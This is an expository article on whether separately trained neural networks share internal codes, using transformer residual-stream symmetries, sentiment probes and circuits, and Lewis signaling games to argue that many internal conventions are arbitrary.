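# Arbitrary internal conventions and the limits of universality across trained neural networks

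## Components, interfaces and the claim of universality

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, a training program runs examples through the network, scores the output with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers choose the architecture and the data, but nobody chooses what the numbers inside the finished network stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work this out after training. Most of its findings come from one network at a time. The universality hypothesis is that networks trained separately end up with the same internal parts, so findings about one carry over to others. One reason to doubt this is that, although the parts of a single network must share a code to work together, it is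 not obvious what would make two networks arrive at the same code.

### How the parts of a transformer exchange vectors

Today's language models use the transformer architecture, and a two-layer transformer is enough to show how it works. Suppose the model has to predict the next word of a short review that calls a movie incredible and breaks off at "This movie is". It first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at its token's position. The residual stream is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

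Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares the vectors at different positions to set how much each one counts, multiplies those vectors by a matrix to extract something from them, and adds the weighted result, through a second matrix, to the stream at the current position. The other kind of part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the activations of its neurons. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero, and adds the result back through a second matrix. If x₀ is the starting vector at a position, and a₁, m₁, a₂ and m₂ are what the attention heads and MLPs of the two layers add there, the stream ends up as

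x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

and a last matrix turns this sum into a score for every word that might come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. In small models it is hundreds of numbers wide, in large ones it can be tens of thousands.

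Layers, attention heads and neurons are *components*, parts of a network that compute some activations from others. An *internal interface* is the set of activations through which one component passes information to another, and its *code* is the rule for what each activation pattern represents.

A stream of only two numbers is enough to show how much freedom there is in a code. An early head adds (3, 0) to the stream when the review is favourable and (−3, 0) when it is hostile. A later head reads the first number, and raises the score of "great" if it is positive and of "terrible" if it is negative. Rotating the whole arrangement by a quarter turn gives a second network, in which the early head adds (0, 3) or (0, −3) and the later head reads the second number. Both networks produce the same outputs. But if the first network's early head is combined with the second network's later head, the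 later head reads 0 for every review. A half turn causes a worse mismatch, because the rotated early head adds (−3, 0) for a favourable review and the original later head then raises the score of "terrible".

The same thing holds at any width. Let W be the matrix through which one component writes and V the matrix through which a later one reads. What the first passes to the second depends only on the product VW, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. For any rotation R, the product (VR⁻¹)(RW) equals VW. So one can rotate the entire stream, changing every matrix that touches it to match, and the model's behaviour stays as it was. (This sets aside layer normalization, a rescaling step that mostly folds into the neighbouring matrices.)

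These versions all have the same loss. In language-model training, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss whatever vectors they use in between. However, changing only the writer or only the reader makes the output worse. Such a code is a *convention*, which works because both sides use it, though another would have worked as well. Signaling games are the standard model of how such conventions arise.

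Some interfaces leave less room for arbitrary conventions than others. The nonlinear function inside an MLP acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neuron activations would change the result, but reordering the neurons along with their outgoing weights would not. The residual stream allows more freedom in theory, since its individual coordinates should have no special significance, but in trained models they do. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. The algebra therefore shows that a great many equally good codes exist, but not which of them training will reach or whether repeated training runs will reach the same one.

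### A direction for sentiment, and the tools around it

An example is the easiest way to learn the field's vocabulary. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for where GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of fairly small language models, represent whether a text is favourable or hostile.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as sentiment. Networks often represent a feature as a *direction*, a fixed vector in the space of activations. The further the activation extends along that vector, the more strongly the feature is present. Tigges and colleagues fitted a sentiment direction by five different methods on a few dozen adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) between any two of the five results was between 0.73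 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.024 with a random direction. The sentiment direction was not concentrated in a few coordinates of the stream, as expected if the coordinates are arbitrary.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. One of the five methods was a linear probe trained to distinguish favourable from hostile adjectives, and its weights form a direction. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that a successful probe shows that the information is present but does not show whether any later component uses it.

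A *steering vector* is a direction that is scaled by some strength and added to a model's activations to change what the model does. Researchers often compute one by subtracting the average activation on hostile examples from the average on favourable ones. When Tigges and colleagues steered a model towards the negative end of the sentiment direction while it continued a glowing movie review, the continuations turned steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent.

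A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises the approximation error and the total strength of the active dictionary entries. Training does not target sentiment, so researchers look for it afterwards by searching the dictionary for entries that are active on praise or complaint, and there may be several.

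A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. For the movie reviews in GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues traced a circuit of nine attention heads. Two of these heads, in layer 7, write the review's sentiment into the stream at the last occurrence of "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Later heads read the sentiment there and also directly from the adjective and the verb. They then write to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. When the researchers replaced the circuit's activations at the adjective and the verb with activations from a review with the opposite sentiment, the prediction flipped in 97% of cases. When they replaced only the part along the sentiment direction, it flipped in 58%. So the direction carries much of what the interface transmits, but not all of it.

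Later work supports that reservation. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote favourable and hostile versions of the same events in different tones and for different readers, then measured the difference between the two versions in the activations of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Within each model, the average difference pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But for an individual pair of texts, removing that shared direction left 83% to 91% of the length of the difference. Part of what was left varied systematically with tone and audience, so a single "sentiment direction" is useful but captures only part of how these models represent sentiment.

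Each of these objects is fitted to a particular model. A sentiment probe for GPT-2 small is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of that model's residual stream, so it is too short to apply directly to a model with a wider stream. The probe does fit a second copy of GPT-2 small trained from a different random initialization, but whether it still detects sentiment there has to be tested.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

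In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues ran an early experimental test of universality. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same data (ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs), changing only the random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The researchers then recorded every neuron's activations over the validation images and searched for pairs of neurons, one from each of two networks, whose activations rose and fell together.

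Some neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart in the other network, while others had none. The other network may still have had the same information as an unmatched neuron. Li and colleagues gave the example that one network might use six neurons to cover the variety of human faces where another uses five, so any one-to-one pairing would leave a neuron unmatched. When they predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, a handful was often enough in the first two layers, but predictions in the deeper layers were poor for reasons they could not explain. They concluded that small groups of neurons span subspaces common to several networks, although the individual neurons differ.

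Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the hypothesis its present name and form in *Zoom In*, an essay on image models that proposed three claims about network internals. The first two were that features are the basic units of networks and that they connect into circuits. The third, universality, reads: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." *Zoom In* labelled all three speculative and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. It described its evidence for universality as anecdotal. Detectors for curves, and for boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned regions, had turned up in four image architectures.

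They also said that proper evidence would require characterising a feature closely in several models, showing that it is the same feature in each, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours. Strong correlation between two neurons is not enough, because they can still detect different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies. Later evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues find support for recurring circuits and computational patterns, but less support for the idea that the representations themselves converge, and recent studies have found the measurements behind that idea fragile.

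### Four claims under one name

Part of the disagreement about universality comes from the word's ambiguity. The claim that two networks "learned the same thing" can have at least four meanings, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

| Claim | What the two models share if it is true | In the sentiment example |
|---|---|---|
| Same information | A property that one can read out of the activations of either | A separately trained probe succeeds on each model |
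| Same geometry | The pattern of distances among inputs | Both place "superb" close to "great" and far from "awful" |
| Same features | Individual neurons or dictionary entries that pair up | A neuron that tracks sentiment in one model has a counterpart in the other |
| Same algorithm | The steps of the computation | Both collect the sentiment at a later word and read it from there |

The first claim is the easiest to satisfy, because any two models that can tell a good review from a bad one must encode that information somewhere. Their geometry may still differ. Sentiment could be the largest source of variation in one model's activations and a much smaller one than topic in the other's, and a probe for sentiment would succeed on both.

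Two networks can also share geometry without sharing features. Suppose a network represents a glowing, a lukewarm and a scathing review as (2, 0), (0, 0) and (−2, 0), with all the sentiment in its first neuron. Rotating these points by 45 degrees gives roughly (1.4, 1.4), (0, 0) and (−1.4, −1.4). The distances between them are unchanged, but both neurons now encode sentiment. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, based on a two-layer transformer and the small model Pythia-70m, that training runs with different random seeds learn the same features up to such a rotation, so the directions themselves disagree until it is undone. However, if a researcher may choose any direction in the second model, finding a "matching" sentiment direction amounts to training a second probe, and the third claim reduces to the first. The third claim adds something only when the units come from the network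 itself, as neurons do, or from a procedure that was not given the feature to look for.

The fourth claim neither implies the others nor follows from them. Two models might end up with identical representations of sentiment but compute them differently, one directly from the adjective and the other through a later word. Or they might take the same steps using unrelated codes. Barez and colleagues call convergence of algorithms weak universality and convergence of representations strong universality. Researchers disagree about universality even for a task as small as modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder). Earlier work reported entirely different circuits in networks trained on the same data, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that a closer look at the shapes of the representations makes universality tenable again.

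Two models may also share some aspects of an algorithm but not others. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of two models of program code, found that the concepts with dedicated circuits depended on the task and were the same in both models. The models differed in the depth at which they processed those concepts and in how the circuits built up over the layers. With only two models, the study could not determine whether the training data, the architecture or the random initialization was responsible for these differences.

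### What depends on the answer

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in each new model. They wrote that if it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". They compared this to studying anatomy in a world where every species had an unrelated body plan.

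The problem is sharper for language models because so much of the detailed work has used toy or small models. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, point out that insights from these models would extend to the largest systems if features and circuits are universal, and that otherwise each model must be studied separately for each task. The doubt also applies to retrained copies of the same model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads. It warns against treating a circuit from a model trained on data about a disease as an account of the disease, unless the circuit reappears when the model is retrained from different random weights.

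If codes are arbitrary, researchers may learn nothing about one model from a direction or circuit found in another, and must study each model afresh. A tool borrowed from another model can also fail unnoticed. A sentiment probe applied to a model with a different code still returns a number for every review, as the mismatched reader did in the two-number example, and researchers would discover the errors only by checking the numbers against reviews of known sentiment.

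## Signaling games: why labels are arbitrary and categories often are not

### Lewis's game and his notion of convention

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signaling games in his book *Convention* (1969) to explain how words could come to have meaning without a prior agreement, which would itself have required words. The simplest version has two players, a sender and a receiver. One of n equally likely states occurs. The sender sees the state and sends one of n signals. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of n acts. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players receive a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. Their interests always align, so their only difficulty is that the signals have no meaning at the start.

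Two tables of probabilities describe how a pair plays. In the sender's table P, the entry pᵢⱼ is the probability of sending signal j in state i. In the receiver's table Q, the entry qⱼᵢ is the probability of answering signal j with the right act for state i. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015) gives the expected payoff of each player as

(1/n) Σ pᵢⱼ qⱼᵢ = (1/n) tr(PQ)

where the sum runs over all states and signals, and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of the product. The payoff reaches its maximum of 1 only if every state gets a signal of its own and the receiver answers each signal with the right act. Lewis called this a *signaling system*. The sender can give the first state any of n signals, the second any of the n − 1 that remain, and so on, so there are n! signaling systems, all with payoff 1. With three states and the signals A, B and C there are six. They give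 states 1, 2 and 3, in that order, the signals ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB or CBA, and the receiver reads the assignment backwards.

The payoffs favour none of the six. If both players swap B and C, two columns of P and the matching rows of Q change places, and the product PQ stays the same. The algebra is the same as for the rotated residual stream, with a reordering in place of a rotation. If only one player swaps them, the pair succeeds in one state out of three. A signaling system is therefore a *strict Nash equilibrium*, meaning that a player who changes strategy alone always does worse. In a plain Nash equilibrium, such a player does no better. When there are as many signals as states, signaling systems are the only strict equilibria of the game.

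Lewis's definition of convention uses both facts. A regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if they all know that everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. They must have this preference because the situation is a coordination problem, which has at least two *coordination equilibria*, combinations of choices in which nobody would be better off if any one person alone had chosen differently. So a convention always has an alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that eating and sleeping are not conventions, even though everybody does both. Greetings are conventions, since some groups shake hands and others bow. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view, and infers from it that conventions are arbitrary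 by definition.

The components of a neural network have no expectations about one another, so the full definition does not apply to them. The parts about an equilibrium and its alternatives still apply. Later work on signaling games mostly kept those two parts and replaced mutual expectation with learning or natural selection.

### How a pair gets stuck halfway

A pair can also settle on a code that works only partly. Suppose the sender uses signal A for both state 1 and state 2, which makes A a bottleneck, and tosses a coin in state 3 to choose between two synonyms, B and C. The receiver answers B and C with act 3, and answers A by tossing a coin between act 1 and act 2. They always succeed in state 3 and succeed half the time in states 1 and 2, so their payoff is (½ + ½ + 1)/3 = 2/3.

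The sender cannot gain by changing alone. In states 1 and 2, signal A succeeds half the time, while B or C would lead to act 3, which fails. In state 3, B and C already succeed every time. The receiver cannot gain either, because A leaves states 1 and 2 equally likely, and the sender uses B and C only in state 3. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) works out what happens if the sender alone switches to ABC, which gives each state its own signal. The pair still succeeds in state 3 and half the time in state 1, but now always fails in state 2, so the payoff drops to 1/2.

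Small changes by both players together do not help. Suppose the sender starts using B in state 2 with small probability ε, and the receiver starts answering B with act 2 with small probability δ. In state 2 they lose ε/2, because A would have worked half the time, and gain εδ. In state 3 they lose δ/2, because half of the signals there are B. The total change, εδ − ε/2 − δ/2, is negative for all ε and δ between 0 and 1. An equilibrium like this, in which some states share a signal and no small change raises the payoff, is called *partial pooling*.

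The coin tosses hold this equilibrium in place. If the sender never used B and the receiver always answered A with act 1, communication would always fail in state 2 and B would go unused. The sender could then try B in state 2, and the receiver could try answering B with act 2. Neither change alone would lower their payoff, and both together would raise it. The coins need not be fair. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* shows that any two probabilities give an equilibrium with payoff 2/3, so these equilibria form a flat square, and only its four corners allow an escape by small steps. The three-state game has nine such squares, one for each combination of two states to pool and a signal for them to share.

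### Strangers succeed in one state out of n

Suppose two pairs have each reached a signaling system without any contact, with every system equally likely for each pair, and the sender of the first pair now plays with the receiver of the second. In state i, the sender uses the first pair's signal for i, and they succeed if that signal also stands for i in the second pair's system. The signal is equally likely to stand for any of the n states in that system, so the probability of success is 1/n. On average, then, the sender and receiver succeed in one of the n states.

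For n = 3, one of the six shuffles leaves all three states in place, three swap two states and leave one, and two move everything. The strangers therefore have a payoff of 1 with probability 1/6, of 1/3 with probability 1/2, and of 0 with probability 1/3, which averages to 1/3. With eight states the chance of full agreement is one in 40,320. A receiver who ignored the signals and always chose the same act would also succeed in 1/n of the states, so on average a stranger's signals are worth nothing, however well they work at home. (Neural agents also fail with strangers.)

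But the strangers' errors are systematic, because the receiver answers each signal with the same wrong act every time. Anyone who watched both pairs could write a dictionary with one entry per signal and restore perfect communication. The two pairs' signals carry the same information and use the same categories, and differ only in their labels.

The figure of 1/n also depends on all systems being equally likely. More generally, let rᵢⱼ be the share of pairs that end up using signal j for state i. Two independent pairs both do so with probability rᵢⱼ², so strangers succeed with probability (1/n) Σ rᵢⱼ². This equals 1/n if every rᵢⱼ is 1/n, and anything that pushes separate pairs towards the same assignment raises it.

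### What learning and selection arrive at

The simplest model of learning uses urns. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the urn that matches what they have just seen and does what the ball indicates. Both then put their balls back, and after a success each adds another of the same kind to the same urn.

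*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) proved that, for two equally likely states, the success rate tends to 1 with probability 1, and the pair ends up with each of the two signaling systems with probability 1/2. Every run starts from the same urns under the same rules, so only the random draws determine which signaling system a pair gets. The counterpart in neural networks is the seed of a training run.

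With more states, success is no longer guaranteed. Barrett and Zollman report 1,000 runs of urn learning for each size of game, with a million plays per run, and count a run as a failure if its final success rate was below 0.8. With three states, 9.6% of runs failed, compared with 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. The three-state failures ended with success rates near 2/3, the payoff of partial pooling. More plays would not have turned all of these failures into successes. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that any arrangement of synonyms and bottlenecks has a positive probability of being the permanent outcome, as long as no single link between a state and a signal involves both.

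Models of evolution give similar results. In the *replicator dynamics*, each strategy's share of a large population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) reviews what has been proved about these dynamics. The average payoff rises whenever the mix of strategies changes, and the mix always settles as a result. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mix leads to a signaling system.

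If one of the two states is more common, some starting mixtures lead to no communication. *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of Skyrms's book *Signals*, gives the example of a state that occurs 90% of the time. Receivers who ignore the signal and always choose the act for that state succeed 90% of the time. If half of the senders always send one signal and half always send the other, the signals carry no information, and the few receivers who start to respond to them succeed only half the time. Selection removes these receivers before there are enough informative senders to make responding to signals useful.

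A small rate of mutation changes this result. According to calculations by Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger that Skyrms reports, if senders and receivers mutate rarely and at equal rates, the outcome without communication is unstable until the probability of the more common state of the world reaches a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. Above that threshold, the outcome attracts nearby populations. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, it is unstable at any probability.

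With three or more states, some starting mixtures lead to partial pooling even when all states are equally likely. Skyrms cites simulations by Kevin Zollman in which 4.7% of trials ended in partial pooling and the rest reached signaling systems. With mutation rates of 1% and 0.1%, every simulated population ended up close to a signaling system. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* supports this result by proving that, with three signals, the resting points mutation leaves near partial pooling are unstable. Huttegger and colleagues still advise taking the benefit of mutation "with a grain of salt", because the outcome can depend on the exact rates.

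Changes to the learning rule can have the same effect. Barrett and Zollman describe a version of the eight-state game in which players add two balls after a success and remove one after a failure. The share of runs in the highest band of success rates rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. They attribute the increase to removing balls, which plain urn learning never does, because it gradually weakens habits that succeed only some of the time.

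*Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (Shearer, 2025) goes further, proving that a learning rule leads to a signaling system with probability 1 for any number of states and any state probabilities. The sender considers the signals one at a time in a fixed order and decides whether to use each for the current state. Once a signal is firmly tied to one state, the sender skips it in the others. Different runs often ended in different systems, so Shearer reported success rates instead of describing the outcomes by their codes.

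So better learning rules remove the failures of communication but don't determine which code the learners adopt, though they can make some codes more likely than others. In one of Shearer's simulations, with five states of unequal probability, the most common state got the first signal in 47.5% of runs, compared with 20% by chance. Two independent runs would both make that assignment about 23% of the time (0.475²), compared with 4% by chance. Trying the signals in a fixed order, when some states were more common than others, was enough to make separate learners agree more often.

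Networks learn by following gradients, unlike the urn and population models. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) studies gradient-based learning and shows that an equilibrium in which every signal is used is *variationally stable* exactly when it is strict. Variational stability means, roughly, that from any nearby point the direction of local improvement leads back towards the equilibrium. So two standard gradient methods, online mirror descent and regularized dual averaging, converge to a strict equilibrium if they start close enough to it.

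In Lewis's game, the theorem applies to all n! signaling systems. Relabeling turns any one of them into any other, so each has the same guarantee, and the starting point determines which one is learned. Partial pooling is not strict and has no such guarantee, but it can still trap learning because small steps cannot improve on it. Sahitaj and colleagues found in their experiments that learning often failed to reach non-strict equilibria, but their games had only two states, and partial pooling of the kind above does not exist in such games.

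### When near misses count

In Lewis's game all mistakes are equally bad, so mistaking a superb film for a good one is as bad as mistaking it for an awful one. The payoffs don't depend on how similar the states are, and a sender and receiver stuck in partial pooling may have merged any two states. This model doesn't fit many real problems, in which there are far more states than signals, some states resemble each other, and a nearly correct guess is nearly as good as a correct one.

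Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009), in *Voronoi Languages*, analyse that case. The state is a point in a region such as an interval or a square, and the sender has only a few words. The receiver answers each word with a point, the word's *prototype*. Both players' losses grow with the distance between the true state and the prototype. If the sender knows the prototypes, the best policy is to use the word whose prototype is nearest. This divides the region into cells with straight boundaries, called a Voronoi tessellation. If the receiver knows the cells, the best prototype for each is the point with the lowest expected loss, which for squared distance is the cell's average. A *Voronoi language* is a pair of strategies in which the sender and receiver both choose this way. Jäger and colleagues prove that the strict equilibria of the game are exactly the Voronoi languages that use every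 word.

The two conditions together leave surprisingly little choice. Take states spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, squared distance as the loss, and two words. If the sender cuts the interval at K, the prototypes are the midpoints of the two pieces, K/2 and (1 + K)/2. The cut must in turn lie halfway between the prototypes, so

K = ½ · (K/2 + (1 + K)/2) = ½ · (½ + K)

which has the single solution K = 1/2. The prototypes are 1/4 and 3/4. Any two pairs that reach a strict equilibrium here will have divided the states in the same place, although one may call the left half A and the other may call it B. The problem has fixed the categories and left the labels free.

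The two-word game on a square has more than one solution. One language halves the square with a cut parallel to a side, for an average loss of 5/48, or about 0.104. The other cuts along a diagonal, for an average loss of 1/9, or about 0.111. Both are strict equilibria, so neither player can gain by changing alone, but the diagonal one is unstable. If both players tilt the cut slightly and move the prototypes to match, the loss falls. Because their options are continuous, the players can drift away from an equilibrium together in tiny steps, so strictness does not guarantee stability here, although it does in Lewis's finite game.

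Jäger and colleagues count languages that are mirror images or rotations of each other as one, but the difference matters when a sender from one pair has to communicate with a receiver from another. One pair may split the square into left and right and another into top and bottom, each with the same loss. The table gives the losses, calculated from the prototypes, when the sender and receiver come from different pairs.

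| Sender and receiver on the square | Average loss | After the best relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Same cut, same words | 5/48 | 5/48 |
| No signals, receiver guesses the centre | 8/48 | does not apply |
| One cuts left–right, the other top–bottom | 11/48 | 11/48 |
| Same cut, words swapped | 17/48 | 5/48 |

Relabeling can fix some mismatches between two codes but not others. Swapping the words for the same two categories disrupts communication most, but exchanging the labels repairs it completely. Communication suffers less when one code divides the states into left and right and the other into top and bottom, but no relabeling helps, because a word for "left" carries no information about whether the state is in the top or bottom half.

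In a rectangle, the two cuts are no longer equally good, but a pair can still settle on the worse one. With sides of 1 and 0.9, halving the longer side is best and gives an average loss of about 0.088, while halving the shorter side gives about 0.100. Jäger and colleagues show that the worse language is still stable if the shorter side is more than √(2/3), or about 0.82, times the longer one. Tilting its cut slightly raises the loss, even though a quarter turn would lower it. In a narrower rectangle, a slight tilt already lowers the loss, so only the better language is stable. Separate pairs should therefore find the same division where the shape of the problem clearly favours one, but they may settle on different ones where two divisions are nearly as good as each other.

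Jäger and colleagues studied larger vocabularies with a computer simulation. When states were spread evenly over a square, a grid of smaller squares was stable with few words, but with many words the cells tended towards hexagons. When some states were more frequent than others, the languages had fine distinctions among the frequent states and a single word for each large, rarely visited region. The categories depend on the distribution of states as well as on the loss, so two pairs with different experience are likely to divide the same space differently.

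Graded losses also reduce the harm done by an imperfect code. In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), the sender is a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the receiver always responds in the best way to the sender's current behaviour. The states are evenly spaced on an interval, and there are as many messages as states. When the sender and receiver had the same interests, every stable outcome in the baseline setting achieved at least 98% of the gain from full disclosure, even if the algorithm started from a policy that conveyed nothing.

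Even so, the codes the algorithm learned often did not fully reveal the state. The algorithm learns by trying random messages, so the receiver shades every guess towards the middle. The algorithm compensates by exaggerating, and neighbouring states at each end of the interval come to share messages. Merging two states in Lewis's three-state game reduces the payoff by a third, but the loss here is small because the merged states are close together.

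### How noise ties labels to meanings

So far it has made no difference which signal goes with which category, because any two different signals were equally easy to tell apart. The choice can matter when some signals are easier to confuse than others. *Effects of noise on the grammar of languages* (Bauch, 2024) adds this kind of noise to the Voronoi setting. The signals are the two-letter words AA, AB, BA and BB, and each letter is independently received as the other one with probability p, which is below one half. At p = 0.1, a receiver who is sent AA hears AB 9% of the time but BB only 1% of the time. Two words are therefore harder to confuse the greater their *Hamming distance*, which is the number of letters in which they differ.

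Let the sender cut a square into four equal quarters and give each a word. There are 4! = 24 ways to do this, and without noise all of them have a loss of 1/24. With noise they fall into two groups. In the first, quarters that share a side have words that differ in one letter, and diagonally opposite quarters have words that differ in two. Bauch's formula for their loss is

1/6 − (1/8)(1 − 2p)²

In the second group some neighbours have opposite words, such as AA next to BB, and the loss is

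1/6 − (1/8)(1 − 2p)²(1 − 2p + 2p²)

The extra factor is below 1 whenever there is noise, so the second group does worse. At p = 0.1 the losses are about 0.087 for the first group and 0.101 for the second. Giving similar words to similar states reduces the loss because most errors change a single letter, and in the first group those errors only send the receiver to an adjacent quarter.

This narrows the choice of labels but doesn't settle it, because the first group contains eight of the 24 labelings, namely the rotations and reflections of any one of them. If all eight are equally likely, two pairs that both use the best possible code have a one-in-eight chance of using the same one. Even when their codes differ, they share the pattern of which words are close to which. This is a much stronger kind of agreement than two signaling systems have in Lewis's game, where the labels of any two states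 are related in the same way as those of any other two.

Noise can also move the categories. In Bauch's example, the sender has four words to describe an interval and, without noise, cuts it into four equal pieces. As the noise grows, the best code makes the two outer pieces larger and gives them the words AA and BB, which are the hardest to confuse with each other. The two middle pieces together shrink from half of the interval to about 26% at p = 0.1 and 14% at p = 0.2. The sender gives up precision about average states to protect the extreme ones, where confusion causes the greatest loss.

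How much the labels matter also depends on the noise. Bauch compared the four square quarters with four triangles that meet in the centre of the square, which is a worse division without noise. Once p exceeds about 6%, triangles with well-chosen words do better than squares with badly chosen ones. But players may not reach the better code. In Bauch's simulations, two players started at random and took turns choosing the best response to each other. They quickly settled on the square quarters, with either the better or the worse labeling, and both labelings appeared stable. To move from the worse labeling to the better one, the players would have to swap the meanings of two words at once.

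## Network components as senders and receivers

The argument from signaling games to neural networks has three premises. First, all the components of a network share one payoff, the loss. Second, an activation pattern has no meaning apart from how later components use it. Third, chance determines which of the equally good codes the components end up using in each training run. If all three hold, two networks that differ only in their seed should compute the same function in different codes. But network components differ from Lewis's players in several ways, so each premise needs checking against how networks are built and trained.

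### One loss for every component

Lewis's sender and receiver always get the same payoff. In a larger group, each player might care only about their own conversations, but Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013) prove in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* that this does not put the players in conflict. When the members of a finite population talk in random pairs and one player changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as half the sum of everyone's payoffs. The components of a neural network share an objective by construction, because training adjusts every weight to lower the same loss.

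Network components do learn from much better information than urn players. Take a network with two linear layers, which turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. If e is the output minus the target, the gradients of half the squared error are

W₂ᵀ e xᵀ for W₁, and e hᵀ for W₂.

The writer's gradient contains the reader's weights, and the reader's gradient contains the writer's signal, so each training step adapts W₁ to how W₂ currently reads and W₂ to what W₁ currently writes. An urn player, by contrast, learns only whether a play succeeded. The extra information in the gradients may keep networks from getting stuck in some of the ways urn learning does, but it does not make any code better than another with the same loss.

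### The same function from different weights

The premise about meaning has an exact form in this two-layer network. As Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, explain, one can replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ for any invertible matrix Q. The output is then W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x. For example, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, let

W₁ = [1 2; 0 1], W₂ = [1 0; 1 1], Q = [1 1; 0 2].

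Then QW₁ = [1 3; 0 2] and W₂Q⁻¹ = [1 −½; 1 0]. Both pairs of layers multiply to [1 2; 1 3]. For the input (1, 1), the first network has the hidden vector (3, 1) and the second has (4, 2), and both output (3, 4). If the first network's reader receives the second network's hidden vector, it outputs (4, 6).

A rotation would have kept the distances between hidden vectors, but a general Q does not. In the first network the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have hidden vectors (1, 0) and (2, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.89. Choosing Q = W₁⁻¹ would put them at right angles. So even how similar two inputs look inside the network can be a matter of convention. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a network that links items to their places in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arrange the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solves the task. (Networks that must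 tolerate noise in their weights have much less of this freedom.)

### How much freedom a transformer has

Transformers have nonlinear parts, which rule out most choices of Q. The table lists what is left.

| Part of the network | Change that leaves the outputs the same | Size of the freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of an MLP | Reorder them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights | m! orders for m neurons |
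| One ReLU neuron | Multiply its incoming weights by c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c | 1 number |
| Heads of an attention layer | Reorder them | h! orders for h heads |
| Value and output matrices of a head | Multiply one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse | k² numbers for a head of width k |
| Query and key matrices of a head | The same, with restrictions in many models | k² numbers, or k with rotary positions |
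| Residual stream | Rotate it, along with every matrix that reads or writes it | d(d − 1)/2 numbers for width d |

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged, because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z). Llama-style models use gated neurons, which have two incoming branches. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that one branch can still be rescaled if the other, the gate, stays fixed.

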